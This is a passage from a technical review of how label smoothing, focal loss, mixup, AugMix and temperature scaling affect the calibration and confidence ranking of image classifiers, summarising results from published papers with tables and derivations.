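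This arrangement discards information about which classes resemble each other. The earlier image had logits (4, 1, 0), and its true class is the first. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, while the network's probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Gradient descent barely changes the first logit, but it lowers the second and raises the third, even if the image looks more like the second class. On ImageNet, Müller and colleagues compared two breeds of poodle with the tench, a fish. A network trained on hard labels placed some poodles nearer to the tench than other poodles, but smoothing removed almost all of that variation.

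The lost information could matter in distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a larger one's probabilities. When Müller and colleagues replaced dropout with smoothing in a large network for handwritten digits, its error fell from 0.67% to 0.59%, but the error of the small network that imitated it rose from 0.74% to 0.91%. In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) dispute that smoothing generally harms distillation. On ImageNet, their ResNet-18 reached 71.8% accuracy when it imitated a ResNet-50 trained with smoothing and 71.4% when it imitated one trained without it.

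### Too much softening

In an appendix, *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) compares a ResNet-18 trained on hard labels with one trained with label smoothing of strength 0.1. The results seem to contradict the improvement in calibration.

| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.12% | 95.51% | 0.023 | 0.089 |
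| CIFAR-100 | 78.28% | 79.08% | 0.049 | 0.066 |

Smoothing raised accuracy slightly but made calibration worse on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the ECE almost quadrupled to 8.9 percentage points. Much of that calibration error must be underconfidence. Overconfident bins can't add more to the ECE than the network's error rate, which was 4.5%, so at least 4.4 points come from bins where accuracy was higher than confidence. This version of smoothing set the target for the true class at 0.90, and the network was right more than 95% of the time. On CIFAR-100 the error rate was 20.9%, so the ECE alone doesn't show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident.

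These networks were already fairly well calibrated without label smoothing. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 trained with hard labels had an ECE of 0.049, about a third of the 0.150 that Müller and colleagues measured for their ResNet-56. This may be partly because Thulasidasan and colleagues used five times as much weight decay. In their main experiments, on other networks, they found that smoothing generally improved calibration.

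Suppose smoothing lowers every network's average confidence by 8 points. A network with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy goes from 15 points of overconfidence to 7. A network with 96% confidence and 95% accuracy goes from 1 point of overconfidence to 7 points of underconfidence.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* reports that label smoothing of strength 0.05 lowered the ECE in eight of nine combinations of image dataset and network. The exception was a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the most accurate of the nine, whose ECE rose from 3.2% to 4.3%. The best temperature for this network after smoothing was 0.8. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so smoothing had made the network underconfident overall.

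Label smoothing can overcorrect even when a model's accuracy is low. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 got about half the images wrong. Its ECE was about 15% with and without smoothing, but the best temperature was 1.4 without it and 0.7 with it. Smoothing had apparently replaced the overconfidence with a similar amount of underconfidence.

### Entropy penalties and focal loss

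Other losses discourage high confidence without changing the labels. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the usual loss:

$$L = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p), \quad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is highest when all classes have the same probability, so the entropy penalty discourages confident predictions. Pereyra and colleagues show that it is closely related to label smoothing. Both penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution, but they take the two distributions in opposite orders, which changes the divergence. As a result, the smoothing penalty grows without limit when any class's probability approaches zero, while the entropy penalty stays bounded.

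The entropy penalty also asks for a finite gap $\Delta$ between the true class's logit and the others. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\beta \Delta = \frac{1}{p_y}$$

The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is about 10 and the ideal confidence is 0.9996, so the penalty hardly restrains the network. With 100 classes and $\beta = 1$, the ideal confidence is 0.28. Thulasidasan and colleagues list an ECE of 0.6 for a CIFAR-100 network trained with $\beta = 1$. That figure is plausible, though it looks like a misprint, because the network was right 78% of the time and its ideal confidence was so low. Pereyra and colleagues tested the penalty's effect on accuracy, not calibration. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error of a network with dropout from 7.04% to 6.77%,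 compared with 6.89% for label smoothing.

Focal loss, which comes from object detection, keeps the hard label but gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \ln p_y$$

The focal-loss paper shows that the gradient for the last layer is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$g(p_y) = (1-p_y)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p_y (1-p_y)^{\gamma-1} \ln p_y$$

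With $\gamma = 3$, the multiplier is 1.29 when the true class has probability 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. The loss is still lowest at a probability of 1, so no finite logit gap minimizes it, but the logits grow much more slowly once the network is fairly confident. The paper's preferred version uses $\gamma = 5$ when the true class has probability below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ above that. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this version gave an ECE of 4.5%, compared with 7.8% for label smoothing and 17.5% for the ordinary loss.

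### Recalibrating a smoothed network

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found that temperature scaling usually leaves more calibration error in networks trained with label smoothing than in networks trained without it. They trained ResNet-32 networks with several strengths of smoothing and kept the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test images, an advantage a developer wouldn't have. The table gives the average ECE over five training runs.

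| Dataset | Hard labels | Hard labels, scaled | Smoothing | Smoothing, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 0.72% | 1.84% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 0.95% | 2.72% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 1.35% | 2.27% | 1.37% |

Smoothing improved calibration on all three datasets before scaling. After scaling, hard labels were clearly better than smoothing on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and equal to it on CIFAR-100. In the focal-loss paper, hard labels also had lower ECE after scaling in all nine comparisons with smoothing.

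The two papers report different results for focal loss. Its proponents found that it still beat the ordinary loss after scaling in all nine cases, while Wang and colleagues found it worse on all three image datasets. Wang and colleagues kept $\gamma$ fixed during training, and on CIFAR-100 their focal-loss network was four points less accurate than the ordinary one. The version that adjusts $\gamma$ lost little or no accuracy, so the two sets of results are for slightly different methods.

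Temperature scaling could do little for the smoothed networks because they were overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others. A single temperature cannot lower confidence for some predictions while raising it for others. On CIFAR-10 the best temperature was 0.96, which barely changes confidence, even though the reliability diagram showed clear overconfidence among the less confident predictions. Smoothing had brought average confidence close to average accuracy without matching the two at each level of confidence.

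The best smoothing strength $\alpha$ also varied with the dataset, from 0.01 on SVHN to 0.09 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was much lower. When Wang and colleagues trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose and the best $\alpha$ fell. A developer who copies $\alpha$ from someone else's training setup therefore has little reason to expect good calibration.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to lost information about which images are difficult. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly, assuming that networks learn difficult images later. With hard labels, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly separated easy images from difficult ones. With label smoothing, they covered a narrow range and showed little separation. The evidence is a set of histograms, which show that the separation shrank but not how much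 of the remaining calibration error this explains.

They also tried the opposite of focal loss, giving more weight to images that the network already classified confidently. As expected, this increased overconfidence in most cases, but after temperature scaling, the ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was lower than with the ordinary loss. If a developer has suitable labelled images for recalibration, a network's initial overconfidence may matter less than how well its logits distinguish easy images from difficult ones.

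### Mistakes that look trustworthy

A system that refers doubtful cases to a person depends on the ranking of cases by confidence, which the ECE doesn't measure. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates make misclassified images harder to detect. Xia and colleagues studied label smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label each pixel of street scenes, changing only $\alpha$ between runs.

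Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the ImageNet networks had to classify every image. When they could decline the least confident cases, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing increased the harm. When Xia and colleagues limited errors to 1% of the accepted ImageNet answers, the smoothed networks had to decline almost every image.

The smoothed targets don't cause this by themselves, because $(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha/K$ rises with $\pi$ and so preserves the order of the true probabilities. The trouble arises because a network fits some images better than others. Xia and colleagues subtract the gradient for ordinary labels from the gradient for smoothed ones. For the logit of the predicted class, the difference is

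$$\alpha\left(1 - P(\text{error})\right) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

A positive value lowers the logit. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the value is about 0.09 for a prediction with a 10% chance of being wrong and 0.04 for one with a 60% chance. If the network was equally confident in both, smoothing lowers the logit more for the prediction that is more likely to be correct.

The networks' outputs fit this account. Among evaluation images with the same confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50's wrong answers had higher top logits than its right ones. The ordinary network showed no clear difference.

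Shifted images made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, and for each ResNet-50 accepted only the 10% of images with the highest confidence.

| Training | Sketches accepted | Share of accepted sketches wrong | Share of all accepted images wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 5.2% |
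| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 10.0% |

Even the mildest smoothing nearly tripled the errors among accepted images, and most of the extra errors were sketches. The same pattern was weaker in the vision transformer, where 6.3% of accepted sketches were wrong under hard labels and 11.9% were wrong at $\alpha = 0.1$.

In the focal-loss paper, label smoothing also made the entropy of the predictions worse at separating clean CIFAR-10 images from ones with heavy Gaussian noise. The AUROC fell from 78% to 72% for a ResNet-110 and from 81% to 71% for a Wide ResNet. When images of house numbers replaced the noisy ones, the AUROC rose from 62% to 69% for the ResNet-110 but fell from 97% to 85% for the Wide ResNet.

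A model whose confidence ranks its predictions poorly can still be well calibrated on average under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues got a low ECE on shifted images with a loss that combines label smoothing and an entropy penalty. A developer may therefore have to choose between more accurate probabilities and a better ranking.

### Repairing the ranking

Xia and colleagues recommend a repair that needs no retraining. Logit normalisation, a method from Cattelan and Silva, first subtracts the average logit from every logit. It then replaces confidence with the score

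$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^{r}\right)^{1/r}}$$

where held-out images determine the exponent $r$. Unlike softmax confidence, this score can fall when the top logit is higher.

A network with 1,000 classes might give one image a top logit of 8.62 and zero for every other class. It might give a second image a top logit of 10, a rival class 8, and zero for the rest. Confidence is 0.85 for both. With $r = 4$, the first image scores about 1.00 and the second 0.92, so the system would refer the second image to a person before the first. This order is useful in a smoothed network, where a higher top logit at the same confidence is a sign of a likely mistake.

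On ImageNet and the street scenes, normalisation restored most of the ranking ability that smoothing had removed and kept smoothing's gain in accuracy. It made little difference to networks trained on hard labels, whose top logits contain little extra information about errors. The normalised score isn't a probability, so it can't replace a calibrated confidence, but it can help choose which cases a human should check.

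## Does mixup make confidence reliable?

Mixup also trains the network on soft labels, but it pairs them with altered images. Each image is a blend of two photographs, and its label gives the proportion of each. Researchers introduced mixup in 2017 to improve accuracy, which it usually does. Its effect on calibration depends largely on how overconfident the network would have been without it. Mixup lowers confidence whether or not the network is overconfident, so it tends to improve calibration on hard datasets and corrupted images but often worsens it on easy datasets.

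### How soft the labels become

Mixup picks two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with hard labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, mixing a cat image with a dog image gives each pixel 70% of its cat value plus 30% of its dog value, and the target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Training minimises the usual NLL against that target.

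Mixup draws the weight λ from the Beta distribution Beta(α, α), whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. This α is unrelated to the smoothing strength in the last section. When α is close to zero, almost every λ is close to 0 or 1, so the blends look like ordinary images. At α = 1 all weights are equally likely, and above 1 they concentrate around one half.

For two images of different classes, the larger label weight averages

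$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\alpha\, 4^{\alpha} B(\alpha,\alpha)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)^2}{\Gamma(2\alpha)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function. At α = 1, $B$ is 1 and the average is 0.75. At α = 0.4, $B$ is about 4.23 and the average is 0.84. The blends are also more uneven at α = 0.4: the larger weight exceeds 0.9 in 48% of them, compared with 20% at α = 1.

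Blending two images of the same class produces a hard label. With ten equally common classes, this happens in one pair out of ten, which raises the average largest target to 0.86 at α = 0.4 and 0.78 at α = 1. Label smoothing of strength 0.1 gave 0.91, so mixup softens the labels more. But these targets apply to blended images, and users will give the network ordinary photographs.

### Better calibration at a small α

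Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to study what mixup does to calibration. They used STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and ImageNet, with several ResNets and an older convolutional design called VGG-16. Since ECE doesn't separate overconfidence from underconfidence, they also defined an overconfidence error:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \text{conf}(B_m) \times \max\left(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m),\, 0\right)$$

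Only bins whose confidence exceeds their accuracy contribute to overconfidence error, and each bin's gap is weighted by its confidence. The network in the first section that was overconfident in both bins had an ECE of 0.08. Its overconfidence error is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.07. The network that was underconfident in both bins also had an ECE of 0.08, but its overconfidence error is zero.

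Mixup generally lowered both ECE and overconfidence error. ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4 and rose at higher values, while overconfidence error kept falling as α grew. Strong mixup therefore made the networks underconfident. A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No mixup | 95.12% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, α = 0.4 | 96.16% | 0.019 |
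| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | No mixup | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 1 | 79.54% | 0.091 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with α = 1 misclassified 4% of the images, so overconfident bins can account for at most 0.04 of its ECE of 0.1. Underconfident bins account for the remaining 0.06 or more. The improvement at α = 0.4 is small because the network trained without mixup was already well calibrated.

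Mixup also kept its effect when Thulasidasan and colleagues trained some networks for 1,000 epochs. The training loss went to zero without mixup, but with mixup it stayed well above zero and ECE showed no upward trend, presumably because the network almost never trains on the same blend twice.

### Four datasets where it made calibration worse

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020) got much less favourable results in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNets, Wide ResNets and DenseNets on five datasets. Two of the datasets, Birds (200 species) and Cars (196 models), have larger and more realistic photographs, and the networks used for them were pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows averages over all the networks on ordinary test images.

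| Dataset | Accuracy, no mixup | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, no mixup | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.76% | 96.01% | 3.41% | 4.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.21% | 80.04% | 11.57% | 3.71% |
| SVHN | 96.32% | 96.41% | 1.90% | 5.00% |
| Birds | 78.51% | 79.63% | 2.39% | 14.22% |
| Cars | 86.74% | 86.67% | 2.06% | 18.13% |

Accuracy rose on four of the datasets, but ECE fell only on CIFAR-100. On Cars, ECE rose almost ninefold, to 18.1 points. The networks misclassified 13.3% of the car images, and overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 4.8 points must come from underconfidence.

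Maroñas and colleagues explain that calibration depends on how often images of a given appearance belong to each class, and mixup ignores these frequencies. It instead assumes that the label changes linearly between any two images. The network's confidence is therefore lower and changes more gradually from one region of the input space to another, but nothing makes it match the accuracy. They suggest that the classes of CIFAR-100 happen to fit the linear assumption.

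Maroñas and colleagues don't test that suggestion, and their table suggests a simpler one, that lowering confidence helps when networks are very overconfident. The ordinary networks were badly calibrated only on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 11.57% against 3.41% or less on the other datasets. Maroñas and colleagues also note that their networks were deeper than those of Thulasidasan and colleagues, but depth is an awkward explanation because deeper networks tend to be more overconfident and should benefit more from mixup.

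Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss equal to the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy in each training batch. With mixup, the penalty cut the ECE on Cars from 18.13% to 2.84% and on Birds from 14.22% to 4.95%. Without mixup it had little effect, because a network that fits its training images perfectly has confidence and accuracy both near 1 on them, which makes the penalty close to zero.

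### Why the same mixup can help or harm

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, analyse a case that is simple enough to solve. Two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, have inputs scattered around the points $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with Gaussian variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $p$ dimensions. A linear classifier estimates $\theta$ from $n$ examples as

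$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i$$

and its confidence depends on an input $x$ only through $\hat{\theta} \cdot x$. Now replace the examples with blends and average over all pairs. If the sample has equally many examples of each class, the cross terms cancel and

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\right]\hat{\theta} = \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\hat{\theta}$$

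The factor is 0.78 at α = 0.4 and 0.67 at α = 1. It multiplies every logit, so in this model mixup is equivalent to temperature scaling with $T$ = 1.29 or $T$ = 1.5, except that the temperature is not fitted to the data.

The factor that would calibrate the classifier does depend on the data. The estimate $\hat{\theta}$ picks up chance patterns that make it too long, and for large $p$ and $n$ the right correction is

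$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\|\theta\|^2 + \sigma^2 p/n}$$

Suppose $\|\theta\|$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. With two examples per dimension, the right factor is 0.67, and mixup with α = 1 calibrates the classifier exactly. With a hundred, the right factor is 0.99, and the same mixup makes the classifier underconfident.

Zhang and colleagues proved theorems that follow this pattern: some amount of mixup lowers ECE when $p$ is comparable to $n$, but any fixed amount raises it when $p/n$ is small enough. They found something similar on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using fully connected networks with 10 to 3,000 units per layer. Mixup with α = 1 lowered ECE in the large networks but could raise it in the small ones.

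A network's size is a poor predictor of whether it needs mixup. The large networks that Maroñas and colleagues trained on Birds and Cars had an ECE of only about 2% without mixup.

### After recalibration

In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute the contradictory results partly to the choice of α. They trained ResNets of four depths on four datasets, and the table gives the ECE of the ResNet-110.

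| Dataset | No mixup | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | No mixup, scaled | α = 1, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.43% | 2.46% | 8.04% | 13.8% | 0.75% | 1.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78% | 2.55% | 6.55% | 10.5% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 5.95% | 3.91% | 7.50% | 2.64% | 3.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.7% | 9.76% | 2.16% | 4.98% | 1.36% | 2.26% |

Networks that were more miscalibrated without mixup required more of it. On SVHN, no mixup setting in the table reduced calibration error. On CIFAR-10, only the weakest setting did, and on Tiny-ImageNet, even the strongest removed three quarters of the error.

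On every dataset, the ordinary network with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than any unscaled mixup network. When both were scaled, ordinary networks were also better calibrated than mixup networks in most cases. Across the four depths, mixup with α = 0.1 gave better calibration than ordinary training in 14 of 16 comparisons before scaling but only 5 of 16 after it. With α = 1, it did so in 7 comparisons before scaling and 1 after.

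These differences after scaling are often a few tenths of a point, which a developer might accept in exchange for better accuracy. On CIFAR-100, mixup with α = 1 raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points and worsened ECE after scaling by only 0.1 points. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, the same mixup setting lowered average accuracy and worsened calibration.

Wang and colleagues trace the loss to the soft labels. Averaged over all the images that a given image might blend with, its target is

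$$\bar{\lambda}\,y_i + (1-\bar{\lambda})\,\bar{y}$$

where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average of the larger weight and $\bar{y}$ the average label. With equally common classes this is label smoothing of strength $1-\bar{\lambda}$, which is 0.16 at α = 0.4 and 0.25 at α = 1. Everything else in the label is noise that averages to zero. Mixup would then share the weakness of label smoothing, which also left more calibration error after temperature scaling.

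Mixup is sometimes a better choice than recalibration, though. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that when classes overlap in certain ways, temperature scaling can leave a network poorly calibrated while a generalised form of mixup succeeds. Mixup also needs no separate recalibration step, which is partly why *ADC-RANet* (2026) uses it in networks that stop computing as soon as an early layer is confident enough. Overconfidence makes such a network stop too soon and give a wrong answer that its later layers might have corrected.

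*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) still finds mixup's calibration highly sensitive to the choice of α. *CalibrateMix* (2025) deliberately chooses which images mixup blends, and applies this to semi-supervised training, where most images have no labels. On ImageNet, it lowered the ECE of SoftMatch, a semi-supervised method, from 9.88% to 7.56% with almost the same error rate.

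### Are hard labels to blame?

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, so Thulasidasan and colleagues tried changing the images alone. They blended photographs as usual but gave each blend the hard label of the class with the larger weight. This did not improve calibration comparably to full mixup, and they concluded that hard labels are probably one cause of overconfidence.

The experiment doesn't isolate a single factor as well as it appears to. A blend of 55% cat and 45% dog gets the label "cat" with probability 1, and a slightly different blend gets "dog" with probability 1. Unlike hard labels on ordinary photographs, these labels teach the network to be certain about deliberately ambiguous images.

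Hard labels do not produce overconfidence by themselves. Suppose that 80% of the images with a certain appearance show cats and are labeled "cat". If the network assigns all the images with that appearance a cat probability of $p$, the average gradient on the cat logit is $p - 0.8$, which is zero when $p$ equals the true probability. Overconfidence arises when the network trains repeatedly on the same limited set of images and can fit every label separately. The small networks of 2005 also learned from hard labels, and their probabilities were well calibrated.

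Wang and colleagues took mixup apart in more ways. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, they report these figures after temperature scaling.

| Images | Labels | ECE after scaling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hard | 2.64% | 76.1% |
| Blended | Soft (mixup, α = 1) | 3.02% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary | Soft, as in mixup | 4.45% | 77.3% |
| Blended across classes | Hard | 1.93% | 76.7% |
| Blended within a class | Hard | 1.76% | 74.6% |

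Soft labels made the networks less confident, which supports Thulasidasan and colleagues on unscaled confidence. But the networks trained on blended images with hard labels were the easiest to recalibrate. Results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, while on Tiny-ImageNet, soft labels on ordinary images worked best for this network. Soft labels seem to offset overconfidence without removing its cause, and they make the remaining error harder to correct.

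The hard-label versions gave up most of mixup's gain in accuracy. To keep it, Wang and colleagues blend each pair twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If the network's outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ blend in the same proportions as the images, the output for the first image alone must be

$$\hat{f}_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)f_2}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

The network can then learn from this recovered output and the image's original hard label. With a version that does this throughout the network, the ResNet-110 reached 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and an ECE of 2.00% after scaling. It kept nearly all the accuracy and was better calibrated than with ordinary training.

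### Noise and unseen classes

Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested whether confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a VGG-16 on STL-10, then ran it on ImageNet photographs of classes it had not learned and on Gaussian noise.

| Method | AUROC, unseen classes | AUROC, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.57% | 73.28% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.28% | 95.93% |
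| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Dropout at test time | 78.93% | 70.57% |

Mixup helped a lot with noise but only a little with real objects. ACET, which trains on noise, had a similar limit.

The scores for temperature scaling are close to what guessing would give. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute them to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images. That can't be the whole reason, because lowering every confidence without changing how the images rank by confidence would have left the AUROC at 80.57%.

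A higher temperature can even improve detection. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made it part of a detector called ODIN, with temperatures of up to 1,000. When $T$ is that large, confidence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. All confidences are then close to $1/K$ and useless as probabilities, but they rank images by how far the top logit is above the average. At $T = 1$ the closest rival matters much more. An earlier example compared logits of (10, 9, 0) with (2, 0, 0). The second image has the higher confidence at $T = 1$, but the first has the greater lead over the average, 3.7 against 1.3, so it ranks higher at $T = 1{,}000$.

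ODIN also nudges each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, which tends to work better on familiar images:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ln p_{\max}(x)\right)$$

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops from Tiny-ImageNet, ODIN raised the AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of Tiny-ImageNet crops accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The AUROC of a Wide ResNet rose less, from 92.9% to 94.2%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes more of the improvement to temperature scaling than to the small input perturbations.

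Liang and colleagues chose their temperature for detection, using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set. Calibration needs a much lower temperature, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But ODIN shows that raising the temperature need not ruin the ranking, so the 56.2% may be specific to the STL-10 experiment. That experiment used one architecture and one training set, a limit Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge.

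A further test added increasing amounts of random noise to the STL-10 images. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first, then rose again as the images became unrecognisable. With mixup, confidence declined gradually, much as accuracy did. At the strongest noise, the mixup network was still right about 25% of the time, while the ordinary network had fallen to 10%, the chance level.

### Corrupted images and ensembles

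Apart from that last test, the calibration results so far are for clean test images. Ordinary networks are usually more overconfident on shifted images, so a method that always lowers confidence should do better there. For their two-class model, Zhang and colleagues prove that mixup still lowers ECE after a shift, provided the shift doesn't move the classes too much further apart along the original direction. A shift that brings the classes closer together, and so makes the task harder, always meets this condition.

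Two studies measured mixup's effect on calibration using corrupted CIFAR images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) tested four single networks in *AugMix*. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) applied mixup to each member of an ensemble of four Wide ResNets in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They also tried BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save computing resources. The first row of the table gives the root-mean-square calibration error, and the others give ECE. The root-mean-square error gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

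| Networks | Dataset | Clean, no mixup | Clean, mixup | Corrupted, no mixup | Corrupted, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 13.9% | 23.0% | 11.4% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 0.78% | 6.15% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 2.1% | 9.42% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 6.4% | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100 | 2.8% | 9.7% | 19.1% | 8.8% |

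In every row, mixup made calibration worse on clean images and better on corrupted ones. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. For BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 54.1% to 59.3%, which could explain about half of the fall in ECE. The rest must come from confidence that is lower or better distributed across images.

Mixup worsens the calibration of ensembles on clean images because averaging the members' predictions already lowers confidence, and mixup lowers it further. Wen and colleagues found that mixup ensembles were more underconfident than single mixup networks. Label smoothing caused the same problem, especially when it was strong. On ImageNet, mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

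One remedy is to apply mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each epoch, the method compares confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images, then blends only images from the overconfident classes in the next epoch. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the epochs, and to cars and ships in less than 10%. For BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 2.3% on clean images and stayed at 8.9% on corrupted ones. The method worked less well for deep ensembles, whose ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images was still 5.22%.

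AugMix avoids soft labels by blending altered copies of a single image, so everything in the blend shows the same object. It passes the image through three random chains of one to three operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, and averages the results with random weights. It then blends this average with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network for giving different probabilities to the original and two such blends. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness.

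On the four single networks, AugMix lowered the calibration error to 3.6% on clean images and 8.5% on corrupted ones, both lower than with mixup. It also cut the error rate on corrupted images from 29.0% to 12.5%, compared with 23.5% for mixup. The mixup networks had a fifth of the weight decay, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. The AugMix networks learned from hard labels and were better calibrated than ordinary ones, which is further evidence that soft labels aren't necessary for better calibration.

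AugMix combined well with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, where Wen and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.59% on clean images and 3.3% on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-100, adding AugMix to the ensembles lowered ECE on corrupted images from 13.8% to 6.7% but raised it on clean ones from 2.1% to 5.13%. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) gives each ensemble member a different kind of altered image and mixes in some unaltered ones to protect calibration on clean data. It reports better calibration and accuracy on both clean and shifted images.

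## Are newer image models still overconfident?

Most of the networks in the earlier sections are ResNets or similar convolutional designs trained from scratch on a single dataset. Newer image models differ in architecture, amount of pretraining data and training targets. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, several of them are well calibrated and some are clearly underconfident. The underconfidence seems to come largely from label smoothing. Underconfidence can also make a model look better calibrated on shifted images than on clean ones.

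### Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers

Guo and colleagues' results raised the possibility that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this in 2021 by comparing AlexNet with six newer model families.

| Family | Design | What it learned from first |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (Vision Transformer) | Transformer that processes patches of the image | Large labelled collections |
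| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers applied to patches, with no convolutions or attention | Large labelled collections |
| BiT | ResNet | Large labelled collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Relative of the ResNet | Social media images with hashtags |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or ViT | Images with captions |

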